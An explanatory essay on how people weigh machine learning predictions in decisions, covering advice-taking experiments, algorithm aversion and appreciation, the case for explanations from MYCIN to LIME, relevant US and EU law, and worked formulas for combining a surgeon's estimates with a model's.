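# How much weight to give a machine learning prediction: judging a model's correctness in human decisions

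## Predictions as advice to a person who decides

A machine learning model learns patterns from past cases and uses them to make a prediction about a new one. Hospitals, courts, lenders and employers use such models, but often a person, such as a doctor or a loan officer, makes the final decision and can follow the prediction or depart from it. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) surveys experiments on this arrangement and gives the usual reasons for it. Safety, ethics and law often count against full automation where the stakes are high, while people working unaided can be slow and inaccurate. The person must decide how much weight to give the prediction, which means how far it moves her final judgement, from 0 if she ignores it to 1 if she adopts it.

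A surgeon booking an operating theatre has examined the patient and expects the operation to last 100 minutes. The hospital's scheduling model predicts 140. She could book her own figure, the model's, or something in between, and it isn't obvious which is best. The model is based on thousands of earlier operations, but she has private information, meaning facts about the case that the model never received, such as the presence of an unusually quick assistant that day. A correctness assessment, which estimates how likely this particular prediction is to be right, would help her most. Without a good one, she will probably move her estimate some way towards 140, and psychologists have a standard method for measuring how far.

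### The judge-advisor experiment

Sniezek and Buckley introduced the method in 1995 as the "judge-advisor system". A participant, the judge, makes a first estimate, sees an advisor's estimate, and then gives a final estimate, sometimes for a payment that depends on its accuracy. The advisor can be another person, the average of a crowd or a model. The experimenter compares the judge's two estimates to measure the effect of the advice. Research on AI has largely kept this order. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how well people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used such a sequence.

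When the answers are numbers, the weight is a simple ratio:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the surgeon ends up booking 110 minutes, the ratio is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 0.25, so she has moved a quarter of the way towards the model's prediction.

The ratio can be hard to interpret or undefined. If the model had predicted 102 and her final figure had been 106, the weight would be 3, which means very little. If the model had predicted exactly 100, the same as her first forecast, there would be no ratio at all. If she had responded to a prediction of 140 by going down to 95, the weight would be negative. Experimenters therefore adjust or drop such cases. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) raised every negative value to 0 and lowered every value above 1 to 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment,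 did the same and also dropped every case in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast. Raising negative values to 0 loses information, because a judge who moved away from the advice is counted in the average as if she had ignored it.

### When the answer is a choice

The surgeon must also decide whether to reserve a bed in intensive care. Her answer and the model's prediction are each yes or no, so she can't move a quarter of the way toward the prediction. In any single case, she either switches her answer or keeps it. The weight she gives the predictions is therefore a rate that can be measured only over many cases, and there is more than one way to calculate it.

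In *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022) used two counts, and their results show how much the conclusions depend on which one is used. In the main experiment, 596 people judged whether a face in a photograph belonged to someone over 21, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to see a partner again. To control which cases the machine advice got wrong, the researchers took the true answers and flipped some of them. A "human-like" aid erred on cases that most people get wrong, while a complementary aid erred on cases that most people get right. The aids were equally accurate within each task and accuracy level.

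People's first answers differed from the human-like aid's in about 26% of cases, and they switched to its answer in 43% of those. With the complementary aid, they differed in about 57% of cases and switched in only 26% of those. People therefore gave the human-like aid far more weight when they disagreed with it. The complementary aid still changed more decisions in total because disagreement with it was much more common. Agreement between person and machine rose by about 14 percentage points with the complementary aid and about 10 with the human-like one. The switching rate is more relevant to the surgeon deciding what to do when her view differs from the model's prediction, while a hospital that wants to know how much a model will alter its decisions overall needs the total change.

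Measuring how often final decisions match the prediction does not answer either question. In the same experiment, final decisions matched the human-like aid about 84% of the time, but in most of those cases the person had given that answer before seeing any advice.

People seem rarely to change an answer when the prediction agrees with it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) left out advice that would only have confirmed a participant's choice, after a trial with ten students in which nobody changed an answer on seeing it confirmed. That sample is small, but in the larger experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants switched away from a shared answer in only about 1% of decisions or less. Confirmation can still make a person more confident, as when a surgeon who was leaning towards reserving the bed becomes certain, and a count of switches would miss this effect. *More Isn't Always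 Better* (2026) allowed for it by asking participants to rate their confidence on a seven-point scale before and after the AI's prediction.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists compared predictions with expert opinion long before machine learning models were available. They began with a simpler question than the surgeon's, asking whether the expert or the formula does better alone. Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* distinguished clinical prediction, in which an expert combines the facts of a case in her head, from statistical (or mechanical) prediction, in which a fixed rule combines them. By then the literature held about twenty comparisons, and in every one the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians. Dawes, Faust and Meehl restated the case in 1989.

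Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, later pooled the studies on human health and behaviour and found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, it did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%, and the methods were roughly equal in the rest. The advantage held across tasks and regardless of the judges' experience. Clinicians fell further behind when they had interviewed the patient, even though an interview might be expected to reveal things a formula misses.

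Kuncel (2013) concluded from such reviews that people are good at gathering information and worse at combining several pieces of it into a single judgement. If that is right, it suggests a division of labour in which the surgeon makes the observations and a formula combines them. Meehl compared the expert alone with the formula alone, but the surgeon sees the formula's output before she decides, so we can't tell from his comparison how much of her own first estimate she should keep. The comparison does show that her expertise alone is not a good reason to give the formula little weight.

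### Discounting, aversion and appreciation

People give most advice too little weight, whoever it comes from. When the advisor is one randomly chosen peer, the most accurate policy is generally to average the two opinions, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Logg and colleagues put the weight people actually give at 0.30 to 0.35. A common explanation is that people know their own reasons but not the advisor's. If they weight opinions by the evidence they can see for each, their own will always look better supported (Yaniv et al., 2012). People also give a group of other opinions about the same total weight whether the group has two members or eight.

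Something similar may hold for AI advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* also estimated weights by a second method, finding the mix of first forecast and advice that best reproduced people's final forecasts. An enterprise AI shown alone had a fitted weight of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79). When participants saw recommendations from both an enterprise AI and a personal AI, the fitted weights were 0.37 and 0.28, which add up to 0.65, though the interval is so wide that the match could easily be luck.

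People discount advice in general, so giving little weight to a model's prediction does not show that they dislike advice from machines in particular. If the surgeon gives the scheduling model a weight of 0.25, she may distrust models, or she may give her colleagues' advice no more weight. Only a comparison with human advice can distinguish these explanations, and Logg and colleagues designed their experiments to make one. In the simplest, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw the advice "163 pounds". Half of them read that it came from an algorithm and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (Both were true, since the algorithm averaged those guesses.) The weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. The man weighed 164 pounds, so both groups would have guessed better by giving the advice much more weight.

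The pattern held for forecasts of songs' chart positions (0.37 against 0.21) and for guesses about whether one stranger would find another attractive (0.38 against 0.26). The researchers called it "algorithm appreciation". They also asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for judgement researchers, to predict the result for romantic attraction. On average, the academics expected people to favour the human advice by about as much as people actually favoured the algorithm.

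Experts had met Meehl's findings with disbelief from the start, and in 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published influential experiments on what they called "algorithm aversion". Participants chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes chose it less often, even though it was more accurate on average than the human, and they forgave human mistakes more easily. Logg and colleagues point out that later writers have often stretched this finding into a general dislike of algorithms. Participants in the control conditions, who had seen no errors, chose the algorithm more often than the human.

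Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion conflict less than their names suggest, because they appear under different conditions. Appreciation appears when people who have seen no track record receive identical advice under different labels. Aversion appears after people see an algorithm make errors, and also in matters of taste, where people have preferred friends to recommender systems for books, films and jokes. In another experiment, participants who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to operate more often than a computer's. That result is hard to interpret because a doctor is an expert, while participants weren't told how good the computer was. Preference for the algorithm also weakened when Logg and colleagues had people choose between its estimate and their own.

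In one experiment, professionals who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result. This finding is more relevant to an expert such as a surgeon than most research on reliance on AI, which has mainly studied novices. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 tested novices.

This evidence is also fairly old, and in a 2019 experiment "an algorithm" was only a label on an average of guesses. People now use AI systems daily and have seen them succeed and fail. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* found a weight on advice of 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. These weights are nearly equal, even though the human adviser was an expert and the earlier experiments had used lay people. One forecasting task can't show that the earlier differences have disappeared, but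 the result doesn't support a strong general aversion to algorithmic advice.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish trusting a model from relying on it. In their 2004 account of trust in automation, Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and could hurt her. Reliance is the observed act of following the prediction. In their account, trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it.

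Trust in a model doesn't always match reliance on it. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may rely on a system she doesn't much trust because she has to. The surgeon might think poorly of the scheduling model and still book 140 minutes because the hospital penalises overruns. She could also think highly of the model because it usually agrees with her, but overrule it on the rare day it doesn't. Reliance has to be measured from behaviour, because questionnaires measure only trust.

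In the experiment with human-like and complementary aids, participants rated the human-like aid as about 6 percentage points more accurate, although it was not. They also switched to its answer more readily when they disagreed with it, so attitude and behaviour matched in individual cases. But the complementary aid changed more decisions overall, the opposite of what the ratings suggested. Neither the ratings nor the changes in decisions show whether participants followed the predictions they should have followed. The terms over-reliance and under-reliance describe failures to do so.

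### What can accompany a prediction

A system can show the surgeon more than the predicted 140. Lai and colleagues list figures on the model's past performance, a statement of how uncertain this prediction is, and an explanation. The simplest measure of past performance is a single figure for all patients, while uncertainty can vary from one patient to the next. An explanation gives information about why the model made the prediction, such as which inputs influenced it most.

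Explanations belong to the wider subject of interpretability, the degree to which a person can understand how a model arrives at its outputs. Some models are interpretable as they stand. If the scheduling model were a short table that adds 20 minutes for a previous operation and 15 for obesity, the surgeon could read it and check the sum. Most current models have far too many internal parameters for that, so developers add a separate method that produces an explanation for each prediction. Four kinds are common, and for her patient they might look like this:

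- Feature attribution scores each input by how much it contributed: a previous abdominal operation added 25 minutes to the prediction and the patient's weight added 10.
- Example-based explanation shows similar past cases: five operations on comparable patients, which lasted between 125 and 155 minutes.
- A counterfactual gives a change to the inputs that would have changed the output: without the previous operation, the prediction would have been 115.
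- A written rationale gives reasons in ordinary prose, these days usually the work of a language model.

*More Isn't Always Better* showed participants a yes-or-no prediction alongside a written explanation that highlighted certain features. Participants had to pick out those features, to check that they had read the explanation. Such an explanation can read much like a colleague's reasons, whether or not it describes what actually produced the prediction.

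## The argument that explanations help people judge when to rely on a model

A doctor who asks a colleague for advice can also ask for the reasons and check them against what she knows about the patient. Researchers wanted computers to give reasons for their advice too, long before hospitals used machine learning. In the 1970s a group at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections and the antibiotics to treat them. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules, which its builders had written with the help of specialists.

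### Explanation in expert systems

MYCIN asked the doctor a series of questions about the patient, and at first, in 1973, it could explain only those questions. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes how MYCIN's builders realised that showing the doctor a rule in English, rather than in the programming language LISP, would partly justify the question being asked. They added a translator, so that a doctor could type "RULE" instead of an answer and read the rule the program was working on.

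The group said it went further so that people would accept its programs. Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that both experts and non-experts are more likely to accept a program that can explain its actions. When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed doctors for *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), the doctors ranked the ability to explain advice first among the features they wanted. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) added that a program's reasoning should seem logical to users at any level of expertise, so the program would have to adapt its explanations to the user.

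Getting doctors to accept advice is a different goal from helping them judge it. If doctors accept more of a program's advice because it comes with reasons, they will follow more of its bad advice as well as its good advice, unless the reasons also help them tell the two apart.

MYCIN explained its conclusions by showing the rules it had used. Its explanations were therefore faithful, meaning that they described what actually produced the output, which many later explanations don't do. Yet a doctor could read a rule and still not know whether to believe it. For instance, a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight might not mention that the drug stains growing teeth. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that MYCIN's rules condensed a deeper knowledge of diseases, and that only this knowledge could justify them. When he reused MYCIN's explanations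 in a teaching program, they helped surprisingly little, because students couldn't supply the missing reasons as experienced doctors often could.

### Explaining models learned from data

Most machine learning models contain no written rules to translate into an explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that can still produce a feature attribution for a prediction by any model. LIME takes one case, such as a document, and makes many copies with some of the words deleted. It runs the model on every copy and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more importance to copies closer to the original. The sum contains only a handful of words, and their weights are the explanation.

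In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu. LIME shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted towards the prediction and that the absence of fatigue counted against it. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that people usually know something about the subject and can use this knowledge to accept or reject a prediction once they understand the reasons for it. On this view, an explanation should make the doctor more willing to follow some predictions and less willing to follow others, whereas the MYCIN group had mostly hoped that explanations would make doctors more willing to follow the system in general.

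The paper distinguishes acting on a single prediction, as the doctor does, from deciding whether to deploy a model. All its experiments with people concerned judgements about whole models. In one, participants compared two models that classified texts as Christian or atheist. The first was 94.0% accurate on held-out posts from the online newsgroups used to train it, but only 57.3% accurate on a fresh set of websites, because it had learned to rely on irrelevant words such as "Posting" and "Host". The researchers had removed many such words from the second model's training data, and it scored 88.6% on the newsgroups and 69.0% on the websites. After seeing explanations from both, participants with no expertise in machine learning usually picked the second model as the better one, even though it was less accurate on the newsgroups.

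In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using only pictures in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies did not. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the model at first, but only three still did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, but the change is large enough that the explanations probably caused most of it.

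The researchers used simulated users to test explanations of single predictions. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user knew which features were untrustworthy and rejected a prediction when its explanation implied that it depended on them. LIME did better than the three methods it was compared with. But the test assumed that people can identify bad features and discount them correctly. It also didn't measure whether users accepted correct predictions and rejected incorrect ones, and a model can be right even when it relies on an irrelevant feature, or wrong when it relies on sensible ones.

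In one of the paper's examples, an image model labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the explanation should increase trust in the model because it showed that the mistake was reasonable. That may be a fair judgement of the model, but for someone who has to decide what is in the picture, the explanation makes a wrong prediction seem more plausible.

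Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that papers called interpretability a condition of trust without defining trust. He argued that if trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model should be trusted without any explanation. But people may also care about which cases a model gets right. If it errs on the cases that people get wrong too, handing it the decisions should not be expected to make them worse, but keeping a person in charge may always be worthwhile if the model errs on cases that people get right.

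Lipton also suggested why that person might need more than a bare prediction. He imagined a PhD student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper and hears only the name of a conference. Even if it is a good choice, she can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. The surgeon from the previous section has the same problem when the scheduling model predicts 140 minutes and she expects 100. Suppose she learns from an explanation that the model added 25 minutes for an earlier abdominal operation, and she knows that the operation was minor. She then has a reason to go below 140. She couldn't have known from the prediction alone whether the model had counted the earlier operation.

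Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued more broadly in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that much of what people want from a model, such as safety or fairness, is hard to measure completely, and that an explanation lets them check whether the model's reasoning is sound in those respects. They thought people can do without explanations if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if long study and real use have shown that the system works.

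They also separated uncertainty from what they called incompleteness. An estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason about it formally. The need for explanation, they argued, comes from gaps in how people have specified the problem, which a measure of uncertainty doesn't capture. This distinction counts against using explanations to decide how much weight to give a prediction, because the chance that a prediction is wrong looks like ordinary uncertainty, which a system could report as a probability. An explanation would then be useful mainly where that probability leaves something out, such as the surgeon's private information or a change in the kind of patient the hospital treats.

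### A map of the research in 2018

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*, mapped the research on explanation as it stood after this burst of interest. They combined 104 papers they already considered formative with 261 from a keyword search, and removed the irrelevant ones to leave 289 core papers. They then collected 12,412 papers that cited the core ones. The map places papers close together when many later papers cite both. To find out what the papers were about, Abdul and colleagues used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. They applied it to the abstracts and to the paragraphs in which later papers cited the core ones.

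Decision support is one of several application domains in their results, alongside medicine, online shopping, smart homes and games. They found that the new work on interpretable machine learning had few connections to the older work on explaining expert systems and didn't appear to draw much on cognitive psychology, which studies how people understand explanations. Researchers seemed to validate their methods mainly on commonly available datasets, while those working on recommender systems and other consumer applications emphasized tests with real users much more.

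The paper doesn't test whether explanations improve reliance or give a rule for how much weight a prediction should get. Its map of the literature can show which groups of researchers cite one another and which topics occur together, but citations aren't evidence that a method works. Abdul and colleagues acknowledged that their choice of core papers may have biased the map. Their text analysis covered the abstracts of only 6,597 of the citing papers, partly because many full texts weren't freely available.

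Even so, the finding about validation fits the LIME paper quite well. Unlike most researchers, Ribeiro and colleagues ran experiments with people, but they too relied on a simulation for the question a doctor faces. Researchers have since run many experiments with real users, so the map is best read as a description of the field in 2018.

### What people want explanations for

For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies in fields including banking, health care and transport. The researchers grouped the reasons for wanting interpretability under three goals: checking and improving models, supporting decisions and discovering new knowledge, and gaining confidence in a model and winning other people's trust in it.

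Judging a single prediction is part of using a model to support decisions. Several interviewees said explanations matter most when the person and the model disagree, because without an explanation the person has no basis for reconsidering her view. Some said that when the two agree, an explanation can serve as evidence for the decision. People making decisions also wanted explanations for reasons other than judging a prediction. Bank representatives, who have an interest in granting loans, wanted to know what would turn a refusal into an approval. Knowing this helps a customer change the outcome, but it does little to show whether the original prediction was right.

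Many interviewees said that their interpretability work often prioritized persuading others to trust a model. A few implied that including explanations was enough to reassure colleagues and customers, because it was a sign of diligence. The MYCIN group had a similar concern with acceptance. But a developer who chooses the explanations that best persuade people may end up with ones that make wrong predictions persuasive too.

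The interviews provide limited evidence about the people who receive predictions. Hong and colleagues found participants through acquaintances and their contacts, and 17 of the 22 described themselves as data scientists or machine learning engineers. Most of what the interviewees reported about doctors and bank staff was therefore second-hand, although one was a doctor who worked with a model for predicting deaths.

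*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers should judge their work by the decisions it makes possible, including a user's decision to trust or override a prediction. It gives the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features and can't learn this from a list of influential pixels. The paper calls for tests of whether explanations improve people's decisions, and concedes that earlier work suggests explanations don't do so reliably.

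Orgad and colleagues also count uncertainty estimates that researchers extract from a model's internals as a success for interpretability. Such an estimate may help a user detect errors, but it may show her only a probability. Someone could accept that studying a model's internals helps predict its mistakes and still doubt that showing the user reasons also helps.

### The argument in four premises

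These writers rarely set out the whole argument. It needs four premises:

1. The right weight for a prediction depends on how likely this prediction is to be correct.
2. An explanation carries information about how likely that is.
3. People can extract this information and adjust the weight they give the prediction.
4. The resulting decision is better than the one they would reach with the available alternatives.

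Premise 1 is the least controversial. If the surgeon knew only that the scheduling model was usually good, she would have to treat its predictions for all patients alike. Judging how likely each prediction is to be correct would let her follow some closely and largely ignore others. How much weight she should give a prediction also depends on her own chance of being right and on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

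Premise 2 is about the explanation itself, regardless of who reads it. MYCIN's rules show that even a perfectly faithful explanation may leave out what someone needs to judge the advice. An explanation can also look just as sensible when the prediction is wrong, as in the guitar example. Defenders of the premise can reply that the explanation needn't be enough on its own, because the surgeon can combine it with what she knows about the earlier operation. This reply works only when she has relevant private information and the explanation mentions the feature that information concerns. It also assumes that the explanation is stable, but one practitioner whom Hong and colleagues interviewed had found that LIME gave very different results depending on the random seed, an arbitrary starting number for the calculation.

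Premise 3 holds only if the surgeon notices the relevant part of the explanation, compares it with what she knows, and moves her estimate by roughly the right amount. She might instead treat the mere presence of reasons as a sign of quality and follow every prediction more closely. She would then rely on the model more without improving her discernment, which is how much more often she follows right predictions than wrong ones. Only experiments with people, not surveys asking doctors whether they want explanations, can settle whether this happens.

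Premise 4 depends on which alternatives are available. The hospital could give the surgeon no model, a model without explanations, or a model with a confidence score, which is an estimate of how likely each prediction is to be right. For some decisions, it could also let the model decide alone. An explanation might improve her judgement but help less than a confidence score she can read in a second. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommended testing explanations on the task itself, such as doctors making diagnoses, and comparing them with explanations written by people. Orgad and colleagues similarly object to comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Experiments that leave out the simpler options can make explanations look more useful than they are.

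The argument fails if any of its premises is false, but explanations might still be worth having. The husky experiment suggests that they can expose a bad model, which developers can then remove or repair so that users don't have to judge its predictions. A person refused a loan may also be owed reasons, even if those reasons didn't help the loan officer decide.

### The premises in law

Some laws depend on parts of this argument. Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, certain software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the health professional can "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them when she diagnoses or treats a patient. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, even if it explains its recommendations well.

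The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. The guidance asks developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how they validated it. Much of this information concerns the software as a whole, though the clinician also needs the relevant facts about her patient.

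The exemption partly replaces the regulator's review with the clinician's. That is reasonable if premises 2 and 3 hold, because clinicians can then use the basis of a recommendation to recognize when it is wrong. The statute doesn't require evidence that they will do so. If clinicians who can see the basis follow wrong recommendations as often as those who can't, the condition gives patients little protection.

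Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output when they see fit. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 14 mentions tools for interpreting the output but doesn't require an explanation of every prediction, so a developer could try to meet it partly with confidence scores or training.

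Orgad and colleagues write that the AI Act mandates explainability for high-risk systems, but the provision they cite, Article 86, gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation. A rejected loan applicant could use that explanation to challenge the bank, but it would come too late to help the loan officer decide how much weight to give the prediction.

Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

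## How much weight a prediction deserves

The right weight depends on how likely the prediction is to be correct (premise 1), and probability theory can give its exact value. That value also depends on the surgeon's own chance of being right, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how often she and the model are wrong on the same cases.

### A choice between two answers

Suppose the surgeon is 70% sure that her patient won't need an intensive-care bed, and the model predicts that the patient will. The model is right 80% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is easiest to apply to odds, which compare the chances of the two answers:

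odds after the prediction = odds before × (chance of this prediction if the patient needs the bed / chance of it if the patient doesn't)

Her odds that the patient needs the bed are 30 to 70. The model predicts a need for 80% of the patients who have one and for 20% of those who don't, so a prediction of need multiplies her odds by 4, to 120 to 70. That is a probability of about 63%, so she should change her answer. A model that is right only 60% of the time would multiply her odds by 1.5, to 45 to 70, or about 39%. She should then keep her answer, though with less confidence. If the model were right 70% of the time, matching her own confidence, her odds would be even.

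The calculation assumes that her errors and the model's are independent given the truth. Among patients who need the bed, for example, the model must be no more likely to miss the ones she missed than the ones she caught. It also assumes even prior odds, meaning the two answers were equally likely before anyone examined the patient.

The prior odds matter because an accuracy of 80% can mean two things. Suppose one patient in ten needs the bed, and the model is right 80% of the time when it predicts a need. Such a prediction raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:1, a factor of 36. If the surgeon's 30% already allows for how rare the need is, she should multiply her odds by 36 too, which gives a probability of about 94%. Multiplying by 4 would count the rarity twice, once in her estimate and once in the model's. But if the 80% means that the model correctly classifies 80% of the patients who need the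 bed and 80% of those who don't, then 4 is the correct multiplier, and most of the model's predictions of a need will be false alarms.

Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, use the same rule with logarithms, so that evidence adds to the log odds instead of multiplying the odds. They call the amount it adds the "weight of evidence". This amount is separate from the prior odds, so a doctor may know that a fever roughly doubles the odds of flu without knowing how common flu is. The weight of each piece of evidence depends on what the doctor has already counted. The surgeon therefore needs to know how strongly the prediction points to a need for the bed, given what she has already taken into account.

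The simple version, which assumes independence, can work well. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) used software to combine people's labels for images with the probabilities from image models. On one set of images, the people were wrong 4.6% of the time and the model 6.1%, but the combination was wrong only 2.9% of the time. On a set of distorted images, the error rates were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. Adding the model's predictions therefore reduced errors even though the model was less accurate than the people. In both sets, however, the errors of people and models appeared to be only weakly related among images with the same true label, which is the condition the rule needs.

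### The surgeon's own chance of being right

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, criticize systems that encourage people to follow a prediction whenever the model's confidence passes a set threshold. A surgeon who has a 70% chance of being right shouldn't change her mind because of a prediction that has a 60% chance, but she should follow that prediction on a case where she has only a 50% chance herself.

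A person may not know whether she or the model is more likely to be right in a given case, because people's confidence is often a poor guide to their accuracy. Ma and colleagues therefore estimated each person's chance of being right. They inferred her decision rules from her answers to a small number of cases, let her correct the rules, and applied them to similar cases with known outcomes. In an experiment, 293 people predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. They trusted the model more appropriately when the method used both their own and the model's chance of being right than when it used the model's confidence alone.

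Even accurate probabilities from both sides may not be enough. Suppose the surgeon's probabilities and the model's are both calibrated, so that of the answers to which either gives 80%, about 80% are right. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, considered every fixed rule for turning two such probabilities into a yes or a no, such as averaging them or following the more confident party. They proved that each of these rules will do worse than the less accurate party in some situations, unless it always follows the same party. (The one exception is that a rule may safely follow a calibrated party who is completely certain.)

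For example, suppose the model gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of needing the bed, and 80 of them do need it. The surgeon might be 70% sure that the other 20, and only those, don't need it. She would then be right every time she disagreed with the model in this group. Her 70% could still be calibrated overall if she were right less often about patients to whom the model gave other probabilities. The odds rule would give each of the 20 a 63% chance of needing the bed, although none of them needs it.

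According to Peng and colleagues, the problem can be solved by independent errors or by data on how the two parties' answers and the true outcomes occur together. Their theorem concerns what a rule can guarantee in every possible situation, so it doesn't show that such awkward patterns are common. But it means that a hospital can't set the right weight from two separate track records, however good they are, without assuming something about how the two records are related.

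### When mistakes have different costs

The surgeon should choose the more likely answer only if both mistakes are equally bad. A false alarm reserves a bed that nobody needs, while a miss leaves a sick patient without one. If p is the chance that the patient needs the bed, then reserving it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm, and not reserving it has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. She should reserve it when

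p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 50, and getting caught in the rain without one is a loss of 100, so taking the umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain is above one in three.

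If the costs of the bed have the same ratio, the surgeon wouldn't reserve it based on her own estimate of 30%. The weaker model, which is right 60% of the time, raises her estimate to 39% when it predicts that the patient will need the bed. She should now reserve it, even though she still thinks the patient probably won't need it and the model is less accurate than she is.

Now suppose that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which lowers the threshold to 10%. She would reserve the bed without a prediction, and if the weaker model predicted no need, her estimate would fall only to 22%, so neither of the model's possible predictions should change her decision. A model would have to be right about 80% of the time for its prediction of no need to justify leaving the bed free.

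The consequences of errors can also affect the weight through the model's design. If developers want a model to miss very few patients, they will usually have to accept many false alarms. Suppose it flags 95% of the patients who need a bed and half of those who don't. A flag multiplies the odds by only 1.9, raising the surgeon's estimate from 30% to about 45%, while the absence of a flag divides the odds by 10 and lowers her estimate to about 4%. She should give this model much more weight when it predicts that a patient won't need a bed than when it predicts that the patient will.

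### Estimates of a quantity

For the length of the operation, the surgeon can choose any point between her own estimate and the model's. With a weight of w on the model, she books (1 − w) times her own figure plus w times the model's. Suppose both are unbiased, so that neither is too high or too low on average. The usual aim is to make the variance of the error, the average of its square, as small as possible. The weight that does this is

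w = (person's variance − covariance) / (person's variance + model's variance − 2 × covariance)

The covariance measures how much the two errors rise and fall together, and equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Suppose the surgeon's errors have a standard deviation of 10 minutes and the model's have one of 5, so the variances are 100 and 25. If the errors are uncorrelated, the weight on the model is 100 / 125 = 0.8. If she expected 100 minutes and the model predicted 140, she should book 0.8 × 140 + 0.2 × 100 = 132 minutes. The standard deviation of her error falls to about 4.5 minutes, compared with 5 for the model alone and 10 for her own estimates.

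Averaging her estimate with the model's would be a mistake for the surgeon. The average has a spread of 5.6 minutes, wider than the model's alone, so she would do better to book the model's figure and ignore her own. Averaging suits advice from a randomly chosen peer. When errors are uncorrelated, a simple average is better than the model alone only if her spread is less than about 1.7 times the model's.

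The formula works only if both estimates are unbiased. If the hospital has bought faster equipment since it trained the model, the predictions may all be ten minutes too long. She should subtract the ten minutes before she combines the estimates, because changing the weight won't reliably correct the bias.

### Shared errors

If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the covariance is 25 and the weight becomes 75 / 75 = 1.0. The surgeon should then use the model's prediction alone, even though neither her accuracy nor the model's has changed.

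*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) helps explain this result by treating a person's estimate and a model's estimate as averages of clues from a common pool. Suppose an estimate from any single clue has an error spread of 10 minutes. The model averages four clues, which reduces its spread to 5 minutes, and the surgeon has one clue. If hers is a fifth clue, all five deserve the same weight, so the model's estimate should get four-fifths, or 0.8. If hers is one of the model's four, the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and her clue already has its proper share in the model's average. Moving back towards her own estimate would count her clue twice.

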